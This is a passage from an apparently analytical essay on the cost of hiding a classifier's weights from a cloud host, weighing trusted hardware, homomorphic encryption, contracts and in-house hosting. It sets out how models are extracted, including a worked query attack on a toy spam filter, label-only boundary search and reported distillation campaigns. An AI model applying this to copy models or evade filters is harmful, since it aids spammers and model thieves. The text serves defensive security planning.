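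The chip makers do not dispute that the attacks work. After Battering RAM and WireTap, a related attack, Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption does not cover such attacks and that it would not register them as vulnerabilities. It recommended a stronger memory setting on newer chips as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to the attack of that name, maintained this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announced no plans for a fix, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. AMD has made at least one exception, releasing updates in December 2025 for another attack that needed physical access (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

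These replies are consistent with the companies' technical documents, but they leave out the host that worries the email provider. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, points out that the same company usually owns the building and runs the hypervisor, the software that controls the virtual machines. The design is meant to protect against that company's control of the hypervisor, but it relies on the company not to tamper with the hardware.

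*TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. This is true of attacks by outsiders and most employees, but not of attacks by the host, which employs the guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that installing their device takes minutes and that the rest of the attack is done in software. They list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and government orders as ways to get physical access. Under homomorphic encryption, someone who opened the server would find only ciphertexts.

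Trusted hardware is therefore a good defence against a rogue system administrator, the adversary Goss and colleagues had in mind, because the administrator would also need access to the server rack or a flaw in the chip. But it is a much weaker defence against a cloud company whose management has decided to take the weights.

Researchers sometimes find flaws in the chip. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that needs no physical access and lets a malicious hypervisor read protected memory or forge attestation. *SKYFALL* presents another, which extracts data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache. Vendors treat software attacks as their responsibility, and AMD registered SKYFALL as a vulnerability. A key-release service can refuse to send keys to machines that lack the latest updates.

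That check is reliable only if attackers can't obtain the secret behind the signature. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server chip, using software alone. Milan derives its attestation keys from this secret, so an attacker who has it can make an outdated machine look up to date. An owner could respond by refusing all Milan chips.

### What organisations have deployed

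Homomorphic encryption is in everyday use, but for purposes other than hiding a model's parameters. Apple announced in 2024 that iPhones use it to recognise landmarks in photos. The phone turns part of the picture into a list of numbers and encrypts it, and a server compares the encrypted list with an index of landmarks without being able to read the list. Apple uses a similar method to look up unknown callers. In both cases the user's query is secret, but the server can read its own database. The examples for Google's HEIR compiler also leave the model's weights readable. Google's Private Join and Compute, released in 2019, lets two organisations compute totals over the records they have in common, such as purchases by people who saw an advertisement, without showing each other the individual records.

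These systems show that companies will use homomorphic encryption when the calculation is small and the data is sensitive. They provide little evidence about the demand for secret weights, because Apple and Google own the databases or models that their servers read and don't need to hide them from themselves.

Trusted hardware is the usual choice for protecting model weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists model-weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt it. The company says it is "researching and building" the technology, a weaker claim than saying its Claude models already run this way. Irregular, the security firm that co-wrote the accompanying paper with Anthropic as Pattern Labs, its former name, includes the cloud provider among the parties that should be unable to read the model. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts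 that such systems will become the default, partly because a thief would have to break the same protection that guards users' queries.

Cohere sells a product of this kind, Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, inference runs in a protected virtual machine whose memory the cloud operator cannot read. That memory holds the weights as well as the customer's text, so the arrangement suits a model owner who rents machines. Intel Trust Authority checks the attestation. Cohere calls this service independent, but if the processor is also Intel's, customers are relying on Intel for both the hardware and its verification.

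NVIDIA has published a design for the reverse situation, in which a developer sends its model to run on a customer's premises. The design uses the same attestation and key release to keep the weights under the developer's exclusive control. Because the customer hosts the machine and can open it at any time, the physical attacks are a more serious problem than they are in a public cloud.

Protected virtual machines are easy to rent, and MIRI names Google Cloud, Azure and Tencent as providers. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues found protected H100s in regular service at Azure and Google, but no cloud that offered the newer B100 with protection switched on. This matters because, by their account, the B100 encrypts its own high-speed memory, unlike the H100.

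A service can be sold as private even when its attestation leaves parts of it unverified. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar examined a "private inference" service offered through the company Venice. The signatures he checked were genuine, but the gateway built its code each time it started instead of running a fixed program with a known hash. The attestation also could not show whether someone had added an administrator's login key, and it did not cover the model weights or the software that served them. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own prototype, which ran on Azure's closed-source virtual machine software, so its users still had to trust Azure.

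An owner should be careful about treating other companies' choices as advice, because those choices don't show that the weights stayed secret. A deployment shows that a company found the cost acceptable at current prices, and a product on sale shows only that a supplier expects buyers. In the DDRop experiments, the attackers copied a virtual machine's memory and then restored the original data. Because the machine kept running and did not detect the attack, a company attacked this way would go on reporting a successful deployment.

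None of the systems described here uses homomorphic encryption to hide a classifier's weights from a cloud host, but this absence is even harder to interpret than a deployment. The overhead may have deterred owners, or they may have lacked the expertise, run their classifiers in-house, or decided that nobody would bother to steal them. Companies rarely explain what they rejected, and some may keep a deployment quiet for security reasons.

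### Contracts and audits

In the simplest arrangement, the owner runs the classifier on an ordinary rented machine and relies on the contract, with no technical protection against the host. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement, for example, promises that Amazon will not access customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law. Biderman and colleagues point out that such promises rest on trust, but a large cloud company has a lot to lose by breaking one, because its business depends on customers who store secrets with it.

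A contract adds no computation, so its overhead factor is 1. However, the owner can sue only after learning that someone copied the weights, which is hard to detect because copying a file from memory leaves the original in place. The email provider might notice that spammers had become unusually good at avoiding its filter, but they could have achieved that with ordinary queries. Even if the owner has proof, a court can award money but cannot make the weights secret again. The exception for legal orders also lets a government obtain the weights without anyone breaking the agreement.

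Audits help somewhat with detection. An independent auditor can check that the host limits which employees can reach customers' machines, logs their access and reviews the logs. This makes casual snooping riskier for administrators. But auditors normally test a sample of these controls over a set period, and much of their evidence comes from the host, so they are less likely to catch a theft that the host's management has approved.

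Contracts and trusted hardware each cover part of what the other leaves out. The host of an ordinary machine has to promise that nobody with administrative access will read the memory, while the host of a protected machine with no known software flaws mainly has to promise that nobody will tamper with the server. Intel advises customers to find out how the machines they rely on are physically protected. A classifier's owner can write those protections into the contract by requiring locked racks, two people present for any repair, and inspection of memory modules before installation. An auditor can verify these measures more easily than what every administrator does in private.

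## What hiding the parameters is worth

How much the email provider should pay to protect the parameters 3, −2, 5 and −4 depends on what it would lose if the host learned them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes three harms from a copied classifier: the thief can use it without paying, can learn how to evade it, and may learn something about its training data.

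A free copy of a model matters most when the model was expensive to make and the owner sells access to it. *SONNI* cites an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 on rented GPUs. A linear spam filter costs far less to train, and a provider that uses it only for its own customers has no sales of access to lose if someone copies it.

Evasion is the bigger danger for a spam filter. A spammer who has the exact weights can test millions of versions of a message without sending any of them or risking an account, then pick one that keeps the sales pitch and scores below zero. An approximate copy can be nearly as useful. If the spammer's estimates are 0.7, −0.5, 1.3 and −1, the copy marks the email (1, 4, 2) as spam but passes it once it contains a fifth "meeting", as the real filter does.

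The risk to training data depends on the type of classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an email by finding the most similar emails in its training set, so its parameters include the whole training set, as Goss and colleagues point out. Kernel support vector machines usually keep some of their training examples too. If the provider trained either kind of filter on customers' mail, a host that could read the parameters could read the emails stored in them. A linear filter stores only one number per feature, which reveals much less.

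### Copying a classifier through its answers

A perfectly hidden classifier still has to give answers, and the answers contain information about the weights. If the toy filter returns exact scores, four queries are enough to copy it:

| Email ("winner", "meeting", links) | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −4 | The bias is −4 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −1 | The weight of "winner" is −1 + 4 = 3 |
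| (0, 1, 0) | −6 | The weight of "meeting" is −6 + 4 = −2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | The weight of links is 1 + 4 = 5 |

An attacker would need 5,001 queries to recover the parameters of a linear filter with 5,000 features. The attacker doesn't need to choose the inputs carefully, because random ones almost always give equations with a single solution.

Many services return a probability instead of a score, but this hides nothing if the probability is precise. Logistic regression turns a score s into

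$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

and the attacker can reverse this with s = ln(p/(1 − p)). The example email gets a probability of 73.1%, which gives a score of 1.

If the filter answers only "spam" or "legitimate", the attacker has to search for the points where the answer changes. Suppose the attacker can submit fractional counts. With nothing else in the email, the answer changes at 1⅓ "winners" and at 0.8 links. In an email with two links, it changes at three "meetings". If the attacker knows that each point lies between 0 and 4, they can find it to within a thousandth in 12 queries by repeatedly halving the interval. After 36 queries, the attacker has weights of about 0.75, −0.5 and 1.25 and a bias of −1. These are a quarter of the real values, so they give the same labels.

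Returning only labels therefore made the attack nine times longer but did not prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries for some models when they could see only labels, but their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs. *TrEEStealer* (2026), which is mainly about leaks from trusted hardware, likewise found that confidence values make decision trees significantly easier to copy.

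An owner can lose this advantage by explaining the classifier's decisions. Some services give a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to an input that would reverse the answer. For a linear filter, if change is measured by straight-line distance, the smallest change is a multiple of the weights. For the example email it is (−3/38, 2/38, −5/38). One explanation therefore reveals the relative sizes of all three weights. Because the changed email lies on the boundary, it also reveals the bias on the same scale. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reviews recent work that sets upper limits on how many of these explanations an attacker needs to recover a linear classifier.

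Rate limits slow attackers down, but only if they can't open more accounts. At 12 queries per weight, a label-only attack on 5,000 weights takes about 60,000 queries. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, that would take 600 days with one account but only a day with 600. Goss and colleagues also recommend limiting the visible effects of a model's predictions. The email provider already does some of this, because a spammer can learn a label only by sending mail to an account they control and checking which folder it reaches. The spammer also has to guess which features the filter uses.

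Larger models are harder to copy exactly. Researchers have recovered the weights of small neural networks that use max(0, y) by making tiny changes to the inputs and watching the outputs. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, explain why this doesn't work on commercial language models. These models take words as input, and an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount. They also contain other kinds of layers, their services round the outputs, and they are orders of magnitude larger than any model researchers had copied this way.

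An attacker can instead train a new model on the original's answers. The copy will have different weights, so researchers judge it by accuracy (how well it does the task) or fidelity (how often it gives the same answer as the original). Accuracy is enough for a rival who wants a free spam filter, but a spammer needs fidelity, because the copy must also reproduce the mistakes that let spam through the real filter.

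### What extraction has cost

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. Making each copy that matched the original on every tested input took 650 to 4,013 queries and 70 seconds to 35 minutes. BigML charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries at the time, so even the longest attack would have cost at most about $20.

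Eight years later, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, so the tens of thousands of scores have only h degrees of freedom. Once an attacker has collected more than h lists of scores, each new list is a linear combination of earlier ones. The attacker can therefore work out h, and can use the same lists to recover the layer itself up to a linear transformation. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, the team recovered h for under $200 and estimated that recovering the layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

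This was a small part of each model, not enough to run a copy. An attacker can get a usable model by training a substitute. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and classification, for under $300 each.

Newer experiments on image classifiers show that the number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on what data the attacker already has. *DivQAT* (2025) reports that attacks that generate their own query images usually succeed but need millions of queries, far more than a simpler attack that uses existing images. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) notes that this many queries can make an attack unprofitable. A spammer doesn't need to generate queries, because real emails are easy to collect.

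The largest campaigns target language models. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, and AI companies routinely use it on their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million unauthorised exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, so a per-account limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would probably have stopped many ordinary customers too.

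In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six Chinese AI companies that took billions of tokens from American models. The companies reached the models directly, through cloud providers, and through resellers that hide who the customer is. The agencies conclude that distillation made training a leading model much faster and cheaper. They recommend watching for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

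Such defences can work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Encrypting the weights would not have reduced this collection, because the distillers never needed the weights. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in July 2026, in which the operators manipulated the models into revealing reasoning that OpenAI normally withholds. They did not break any encryption or compromise a database.

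### Who can ask the questions

Under homomorphic encryption the host gets back only ciphertexts, so it cannot mount any of these attacks on the encrypted filter unless it colludes with someone who holds the key or can see what the provider does with the answers. The host can still open an email account and send itself test messages, as any spammer can.

| Where the filter runs | What the host can get | What a spammer with an account can get |
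|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rented machine | The weights | Labels |
| Homomorphic encryption, provider holds the key | Ciphertexts | Labels |
| Trusted hardware that gives the host labels | Labels, possibly in unlimited numbers | Labels |

Encryption removes the host's advantage over other attackers but does not change what a spammer can do. Trusted hardware protects less if the host needs readable labels to delete spam, because a host that can submit its own emails can run the label-only attack at full speed. The provider could prevent this by having the protected program either accept only emails the provider has signed or limit the number of queries.

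### The expected-loss test

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, give a simple way to value a protection. Let t be the chance that someone attempts a theft, λ the loss if it succeeds, v the chance that an attempt succeeds without the protection, and S the chance that it succeeds with it. The protection's expected benefit is

$$(v - S)\,t\,\lambda$$

An owner who cares only about average costs should pay no more than this. On an ordinary rented machine, v is close to 1 because a host that tries to read the weights will succeed. Homomorphic encryption brings S close to zero. A weight disguise that takes 12 seconds to break leaves S close to 1, so it is worth almost nothing.

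Suppose the email provider would lose $500,000 in departing customers and extra work if its weights leaked, and that a protection would stop nine attempts out of ten. The result depends on how likely the host is to try:

| Chance of an attempt per year | Expected loss without protection | Expected loss with protection | Most the protection is worth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $500 | $50 | $450 |
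| 1% | $5,000 | $500 | $4,500 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |

These figures are too high if spammers are likely to copy the filter anyway. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they will build an equally useful copy from queries within the year, whatever the host does. A theft by the host then does extra damage only in the other 20% of cases, so in the middle row the protection is worth $900 instead of $4,500. Gordon and Loeb similarly note that when threats overlap, a second breach may add nothing to the first. An owner who has done little to stop users from copying the filter should usually fix that before paying to hide the weights from the host.

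### How often hosts steal models

The provider can estimate its loss from its own accounts, and the protection's strength from proofs and attack experiments. It has very little evidence of how likely the host is to try to steal the parameters, because the thefts that companies and governments have documented in detail were by users. Attack experiments show what a host could do but don't measure how often hosts try.

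Research on AI services seldom considers this kind of theft. *From Models to Services* sorts 120 studies by the type of attacker they assume, and notes that most research centred on the model assumes the service provider is trustworthy. It lists a dishonest provider's aims as reading customers' data, substituting a different model and misreporting usage. It doesn't list copying a customer's weights, probably because the provider in these studies usually owns the model.

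A lack of known cases would not show how often theft happens, because owners might not notice it. Suppose that 1,000 owners each rented machines for a year and none reported a theft. If owners noticed every theft, statisticians could be 95% confident that the yearly rate was below about 0.3%. If owners noticed only one theft in ten, that upper limit would be about 3%. This tenfold difference, which comes entirely from the assumption about detection, is as large as the gap between two rows of the table.

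The owner can still consider who has a motive to copy the parameters. A large cloud company would gain too little from copying a small provider's spam filter to risk its own reputation. A dishonest employee has less to lose and might find a spammer willing to pay for the parameters. The company itself has more reason to copy a model that cost millions to train or that a government wants.

### The Gordon–Loeb rule

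Gordon and Loeb also asked how much an owner should spend when protection comes in any amount. They combine t and λ into L = tλ, so the expected loss without extra protection is vL. If spending z lowers the chance of success to S(z, v), the owner should choose z to maximise

$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z$$

They assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that the risk approaches zero but never reaches it. For two families of functions S, they proved that the best amount is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss:

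$$z^* < \frac{1}{e}\,vL$$

In one family, every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so S = ve^(−cz) for some c. The best amount to spend is then z* = ln(cvL)/c. Dividing by the expected loss, vL, and writing u for cvL gives ln(u)/u, which has a maximum of 1/e, or about 37%, at u = e. The 37% is an upper limit, and the best amount is often much lower. In an example from the other family, the expected loss is $400,000 and the first $100,000 of spending halves the risk. The best amount to spend is that $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss.

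The rule does not hold for every function that meets the assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considers protection that can remove the risk completely at a price b:

$$S = v\left(1 - \frac{z}{b}\right)^k \quad \text{for } z < b$$

Suppose k is 2 and b equals the expected loss, $5,000. The owner should spend $2,500, or 50% of the expected loss. This reduces the expected loss to a quarter, $1,250, for a total of $3,750, the lowest possible. Willemson shows that the best amount can be arbitrarily close to 50% under Gordon and Loeb's own conditions, and close to 100% if the second derivative of S need not be continuous. Gordon and Loeb's ceiling fails here because each dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the one before. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, accepts that the ceiling has such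 exceptions, although mathematicians have extended it to many other functions.

Gordon and Loeb's rule excludes catastrophic losses, which an owner would reasonably pay more than the average loss to prevent, so it does not cover the national-security classifiers that worry Goss and colleagues. The rule also assumes that the threat is fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who chooses how much to invest, and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model implies.

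The rule's most serious problem for a classifier's owner is that it assumes no fixed costs. An owner cannot get partial protection by buying a tenth of a homomorphic encryption system. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension*, found that smooth models also fit badly when companies choose between a few fixed levels of security, and built a stepwise version.

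In the middle row of the table, the expected loss is $5,000, so the 37% rule would limit spending to about $1,840. But if the only suitable protection costs $3,000 a year and reduces the expected loss by $4,500, the provider gains $1,500 by buying it, even though the price is 60% of the expected loss. If it costs $5,000, the provider should buy nothing.

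## The cost against running the classifier in-house

By Goss and colleagues' rule, an email provider will pay for protected cloud use only if it costs less than running the filter in-house.

The comparison has these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Emails classified per month |
| c | Cloud's charge for classifying one email without protection |
| k | Overhead factor |
| T | Cost of traffic per email |
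| D | Cost per email of the provider's own encryption and decryption |
| K | Monthly cost of storing evaluation keys at the host |
| h | In-house running cost per email |
| F | Monthly fixed cost of running in-house, such as hardware and maintenance |

Protected cloud use is cheaper if

$$kc + T + D + \frac{K}{N} < h + \frac{F}{N}$$

Solving for k gives the break-even overhead factor:

$$k^* = \frac{h - T - D + (F-K)/N}{c}$$

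The prices in this example are invented. Per million emails, the cloud charges $10, traffic costs $2, and the provider's own encryption and decryption cost $3. Key storage costs $20 a month. Running in-house costs $15 per million emails plus $200 a month. At one million emails a month, the break-even factor is (15 − 2 − 3 + 180)/10 = 19. At ten million a month, the factor falls to 2.8 because the fixed costs are spread over more emails.

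Low volumes therefore favour the cloud, but only if renting removes the fixed costs. A provider that uses homomorphic encryption still needs its own machine to decrypt the answers. If that machine can also run the filter, renting avoids no fixed cost, so F is zero. In the example with one million emails, running the filter in-house then costs $15 a month, while renting costs $25 for traffic, decryption and key storage, even if the cloud charges nothing for its computation.

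### The price of a processor cycle

Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, accepted that computing on encrypted data is possible in principle, but argued that the techniques of the time "would more than undo the economy gained by the outsourcing". Chen and Sion (2010) tested this claim in *On securing untrusted clouds with cryptography* by calculating the full cost of one processor cycle in different settings. A cycle cost about 0.5 picocents (a picocent is 10⁻¹⁴ dollars) in an efficient cloud and nearly 27 picocents in a small company.

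*To Cloud or Not To* (Sion, 2012), a set of lecture slides, lists reasons for the gap. Large clouds use custom hardware and efficient cooling, and they keep their processors busy by moving work between time zones. Small companies buy standard machines that are often idle.

These two prices limit the overhead factor k. Even if traffic, decryption and key storage cost nothing, protected cloud use is cheaper only if k × 0.5 is less than 27, so k must be below 54. Most owners face a lower limit. Sion puts a cycle at 0.58 picocents in the cloud and 6 to 27 outside it, which gives a limit between 10 and 47. Customers also pay the cloud's price rather than its cost. At 2.36 picocents, the highest figure Sion lists for Amazon in about 2009, the limit for a small company is 11.

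The fraud classifier compiled with HEIR has an overhead factor of about 4,000, far above any of these ceilings. Even disguised arithmetic in code, with a factor of about 62, is too slow. Bae and colleagues' large matrix products, with factors of 4 to 12, are the only homomorphic results that might be cheap enough, but those factors don't cover the rest of the network.

Chen and Sion concluded that Diffie was right, and that secure outsourcing could cost several orders of magnitude more than doing the same work locally. Their examples were mostly database tasks. Bristol Cryptography Blog's *Cryptography and Security in Clouds II* (2011) reports one of their results, that searching encrypted data in the cloud saved money only if each answer was shorter than 36 bytes. Encryption software has improved greatly since then, so these results are out of date. The ceiling depends only on the gap between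 cloud and in-house prices, not on the software.

More recent prices suggest that the gap is often much smaller than 54. Coding Horror's *The Cloud Is Just Someone Else's Computer* compares a small computer, bought and placed in a data centre, with a similar rented server at prices from about 2019. Over three years, the owned machine cost $2,044, including $29 a month for hosting, and the rented one cost $5,760. On these figures the ceiling is about 0.4, so the cloud costs more even without protection.

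That comparison leaves out labour. Two extra hours of maintenance a month at $50 an hour would add $3,600 to the cost of the owned machine, making the two options about equally expensive. Chen and Sion's figure of 27 picocents is much higher, partly because a small company's processors do little useful work for their price.

Idle time matters for GPUs too. The imec paper *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) used 64 coding tasks to compare owned GPUs, rented ones and commercial services. It found that an owned machine costs about as much as a rented one per hour of actual work. An owner with the same pattern of use would have a ceiling of about 1.

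| Price comparison | Highest overhead factor that could pay |
|---|---|
| Small company and efficient cloud (Chen and Sion) | 54 |
| Small company and Amazon's highest figure (Sion) | 11 |
| Owned and rented small server, no labour (Coding Horror) | 0.4 |
| Owned and rented GPU, per working hour (imec) | About 1 |

### The cost of moving data

The ceiling of 54 leaves out the cost of network traffic, which can make the cloud more expensive than running in-house even without encryption. Chen and Sion (2011), in *To cloud or not to cloud?*, found that a company that is the only user of a cloud application saves money only if the application uses at least 1,000 processor cycles for every 32 bits it sends or receives. Sion's later slides give the threshold as 4,000 cycles.

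Outsourcing saves money only if it moves enough cycles to the cloud to cover the cost of transferring the data. Sion puts the cost of transferring one bit at 800 to 6,000 picocents, so 32 bits cost at least 25,600 picocents. Each cycle moved to the cloud saves between 5.4 and 26.4 picocents. With the cheapest traffic and the largest saving, the threshold for 32 bits is 25,600/26.4, or about 970 cycles. With the most expensive traffic and the smallest saving, it is about 35,000 cycles. Sion expected the threshold to rise over time because computing power was growing faster than network speeds.

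A linear filter does one multiplication per input number, which is hundreds of times too few. The fraud classifier does about 18,800 multiplications on 82 numbers, or roughly 230 per number, which is still too few. A provider that keeps its emails on its own premises would therefore lose money by sending either kind of input to a cloud, protected or not. BERT-Base easily does enough, with about 86 million multiplications per token of a 128-token text.

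Chen and Sion found, however, that almost any application serving many outside customers is cheaper to run in the cloud, because large clouds have better network connections. In Sion's figures, traffic between an outside customer and the application costs the owner more than 5,000 picocents a bit in-house but a little over 500 in the cloud.

Homomorphic encryption cancels this advantage for a small classifier. The 82 numbers in a fraud query take up 328 bytes at 32 bits each. An encrypted query or answer might take half a megabyte, about what Belfort reports for a request to its encrypted language model. That is 1,500 times as much data at a tenth of the price, so the traffic would cost 150 times as much as unencrypted in-house traffic.

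An email provider that already keeps its customers' mail in the cloud doesn't pay to send it there again. But the host still has to return encrypted scores to the provider, and each encrypted score may be larger than the email itself unless the host packs many scores into one ciphertext.

### A million fraud checks

Kun's timings for the fraud classifier are detailed enough for a full calculation. The table uses an assumed price of 4 cents an hour for one CPU thread, both in the cloud and in-house. This is in line with the older prices. A 3-gigahertz thread at that price costs 0.37 picocents a cycle, and the rented server in Coding Horror's comparison cost 2.7 cents an hour for each virtual processor. The other assumptions are that each answer is a half-megabyte ciphertext and that traffic costs 5 to 12 cents a gigabyte, the range Sion gives for 2012.

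| Step | Who does it | Time per check | Cost per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the encrypted classifier | Host | 2.02 s | $22.45 |
| Encrypt the input | Owner | 19.4 ms | $0.22 |
| Decrypt the answer | Owner | 0.49 ms | $0.005 |
| Return the answer | Network | Not measured | $25 to $60 |
| Run the classifier in-house, unencrypted | Owner | 0.52 ms | $0.006 |

The encrypted service costs about $48 to $83 per million checks, compared with just over half a cent in-house. Traffic makes the gap at least twice as large as the 4,000-fold slowdown alone would. Even if an in-house thread cost 54 times as much as a cloud thread, running the classifier in-house would cost only 31 cents per million checks.

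Even if the cloud were free, the owner would do less work by classifying the transaction itself. Encrypting an input and decrypting the answer take the owner 19.9 milliseconds, 38 times as long as running the classifier.

An owner who hides only the weights can skip encrypting the input. Decrypting the answer then takes 0.035 milliseconds less than running the classifier. Over a million checks, the difference is 35 seconds of processor time, worth 0.04 cents.

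The difference of 0.035 milliseconds means little because Kun timed encryption and decryption in a cryptography library but ran the unencrypted classifier in ordinary machine-learning software. An owner who processed transactions in batches would probably avoid most of the 0.52 milliseconds, and would then lose time by decrypting one ciphertext per answer.

Packing could also reduce the cost of encryption. A ciphertext with 32,000 slots can hold about 250 copies of the network's widest layer. If the host could process 250 transactions in the same two seconds, its charge would fall to 9 cents per million checks, and traffic would cost 10 to 24 cents. That is still at least 30 times the cost of running unbatched in-house. At a million checks a month, the host would have to wait about 11 minutes to fill each ciphertext, which is too long for a customer paying at a till.

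A company could easily afford $83 a month, so for a classifier this small the cost of staff matters more than the overhead factor. Kun writes that preparing a trained model for HEIR is not yet automated, and that balancing precision against speed requires expertise in homomorphic encryption. One day of an expert's time, at an assumed $800, would cost as much as 10 to 17 months of the encrypted service. An owner who runs the fraud classifier in-house avoids that expense too. Almost any computer the company already has is fast enough, since one thread can do about 165 million checks a day.

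### Large models and occasional peaks

Outsourcing a larger model saves the owner more computation, while the work of encrypting and decrypting depends mainly on the length of the input and output. For a language model that reads a short email and answers with one word, traffic, encryption and decryption therefore cost the owner less than running the model in-house. Whether outsourcing saves money overall then depends on the host's overhead factor and on how often the owner would use its own hardware.

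This comparison assumes that a rented GPU costs $4 an hour and an owned one costs $2 an hour, busy or idle, which comes to $17,520 a year. Owning and renting cost the same if the GPU is busy half the time. In the table, trusted hardware adds 5% to the rental price, and homomorphic encryption multiplies it by 1,200, the lower estimate for Belfort's Bel-0.

| Hours of GPU work a year | Owned | Rented, unprotected | Rented, trusted hardware | Rented, homomorphic encryption |
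|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | $17,520 | $288 | $302 | $345,600 |
| 520 | $17,520 | $2,080 | $2,184 | $2.5 million |
| 8,760 | $17,520 | $35,040 | $36,792 | $42 million |

Homomorphic encryption costs less than running the classifier in-house only if the owner needs less than four hours of GPU work a year. Trusted hardware costs less up to about 4,170 hours, or 48% of the year. If owning the GPU cost $4 an hour instead of $2, those limits would double to about seven hours and 95% of the year.

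Renting makes the most sense for occasional peaks. An email provider might own one GPU but need ten during a three-day wave of spam each year. Owning nine more would cost $157,680 a year. Renting nine for those 72 hours would cost $2,592 without protection, or about $2,720 with trusted hardware. Renting would save money with any protection whose overhead factor is below 61.

Homomorphic encryption with a 1,200-fold overhead would cost $3.1 million. The provider would also need the equivalent of 10,800 GPUs running at once to keep up with the mail. It could instead encrypt emails during the wave and classify them over the following months, but customers would have read the spam by then.

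### Other key-holders and legal duties

If an owner sells its classifier to other companies, the customers can hold the key and do the encryption and decryption. This shifts the cost D from the owner to the customers, who may expect a lower price in return. The weights stay hidden only if the customers are unable or unwilling to help the host decrypt them.

A key-holder may have too little computing power to run the task. The Bristol Cryptography Blog gives the example of doctors who need information from a remote health database. It suggests that their health service might pay less for an encrypted query service, despite the overhead, than for maintaining its own computers. In the adoption rule, F is then high and N is low.

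The example is weaker for classifiers, because a computer that can encrypt a query and decrypt the answer can usually run a small classifier, though it may not have room for a national database. The doctors also wanted to hide their queries, not a program's parameters. If a classifier's weights were secret, the doctors could not run their own copy, because they would then have the weights.

A law or contract may forbid the owner to show its weights to a cloud company. The owner then cannot use an ordinary rented machine but can normally still run the classifier in-house, so the restriction alone does not make encryption worthwhile.

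Encryption can be worth paying for if the classifier's owner cannot run it in-house. For example, a hospital might be forbidden to send patient records outside its building, while the company that makes a diagnostic classifier refuses to reveal the weights to the hospital. The company then has no in-house cost to compare against, and only has to decide whether each answer is worth its price. At $83 per million checks, an encrypted check costs less than a hundredth of a cent. A hospital could afford far more than that for a diagnosis, and would probably accept a wait of several minutes.

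The hospital hosts the classifier and can read the inputs, so the company needs to encrypt only the weights. The company also has to decrypt the answers, or give the hospital a way to decrypt them without giving it a key to the weights. If an answer reveals too much about the patient to be sent to the company, they need a more complicated protocol with two keys.

### Trusted hardware and secret sharing

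The cryptographic parts of the adoption rule barely matter if the email provider uses trusted hardware. The program inside the processor produces readable answers, so T is the cost of ordinary traffic, D is close to zero, and there are no evaluation keys. The overhead factor for a linear filter is about 1.05, so protected renting is cheaper than running the filter in-house whenever the in-house cost exceeds that of ordinary renting by more than about 5%.

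The fraud classifier would still cost about 0.6 cents per million checks if the owner paid only for the time it used. Renting a thread all year costs $350 at the assumed price, and protection adds about $18. That is little money, but an owner with spare capacity in-house would pay almost nothing.

The percentage slowdown matters more for large models. Renting a GPU all year at $4 an hour costs $35,040. If the owner has to rent extra time to do the same work, a 1% slowdown adds about $350 and a 28.5% slowdown adds almost $10,000. Protection was worth $4,500 a year in the earlier example, so the provider there should accept the first slowdown but not the second.

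Cloud companies may charge more for protected machines, and owners have to pay people to run the key-release service and approve each version of the program. Some available software isn't ready for this use. For example, Biderman and colleagues describe their code as an unaudited academic demonstration. If maintaining the system took five days a year at $800 a day, it would cost $4,000, which is more than the extra computing costs in most of these examples.

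Secret sharing also adds little overhead for a linear filter. But the provider has to send the email's features to both clouds, which fails the traffic test if the provider could have computed the score where the email already was. Secret sharing is more useful for an owner whose customers send their inputs directly to the two clouds, because the owner then doesn't need its own server to handle each query.

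### The price of a disguise that fails

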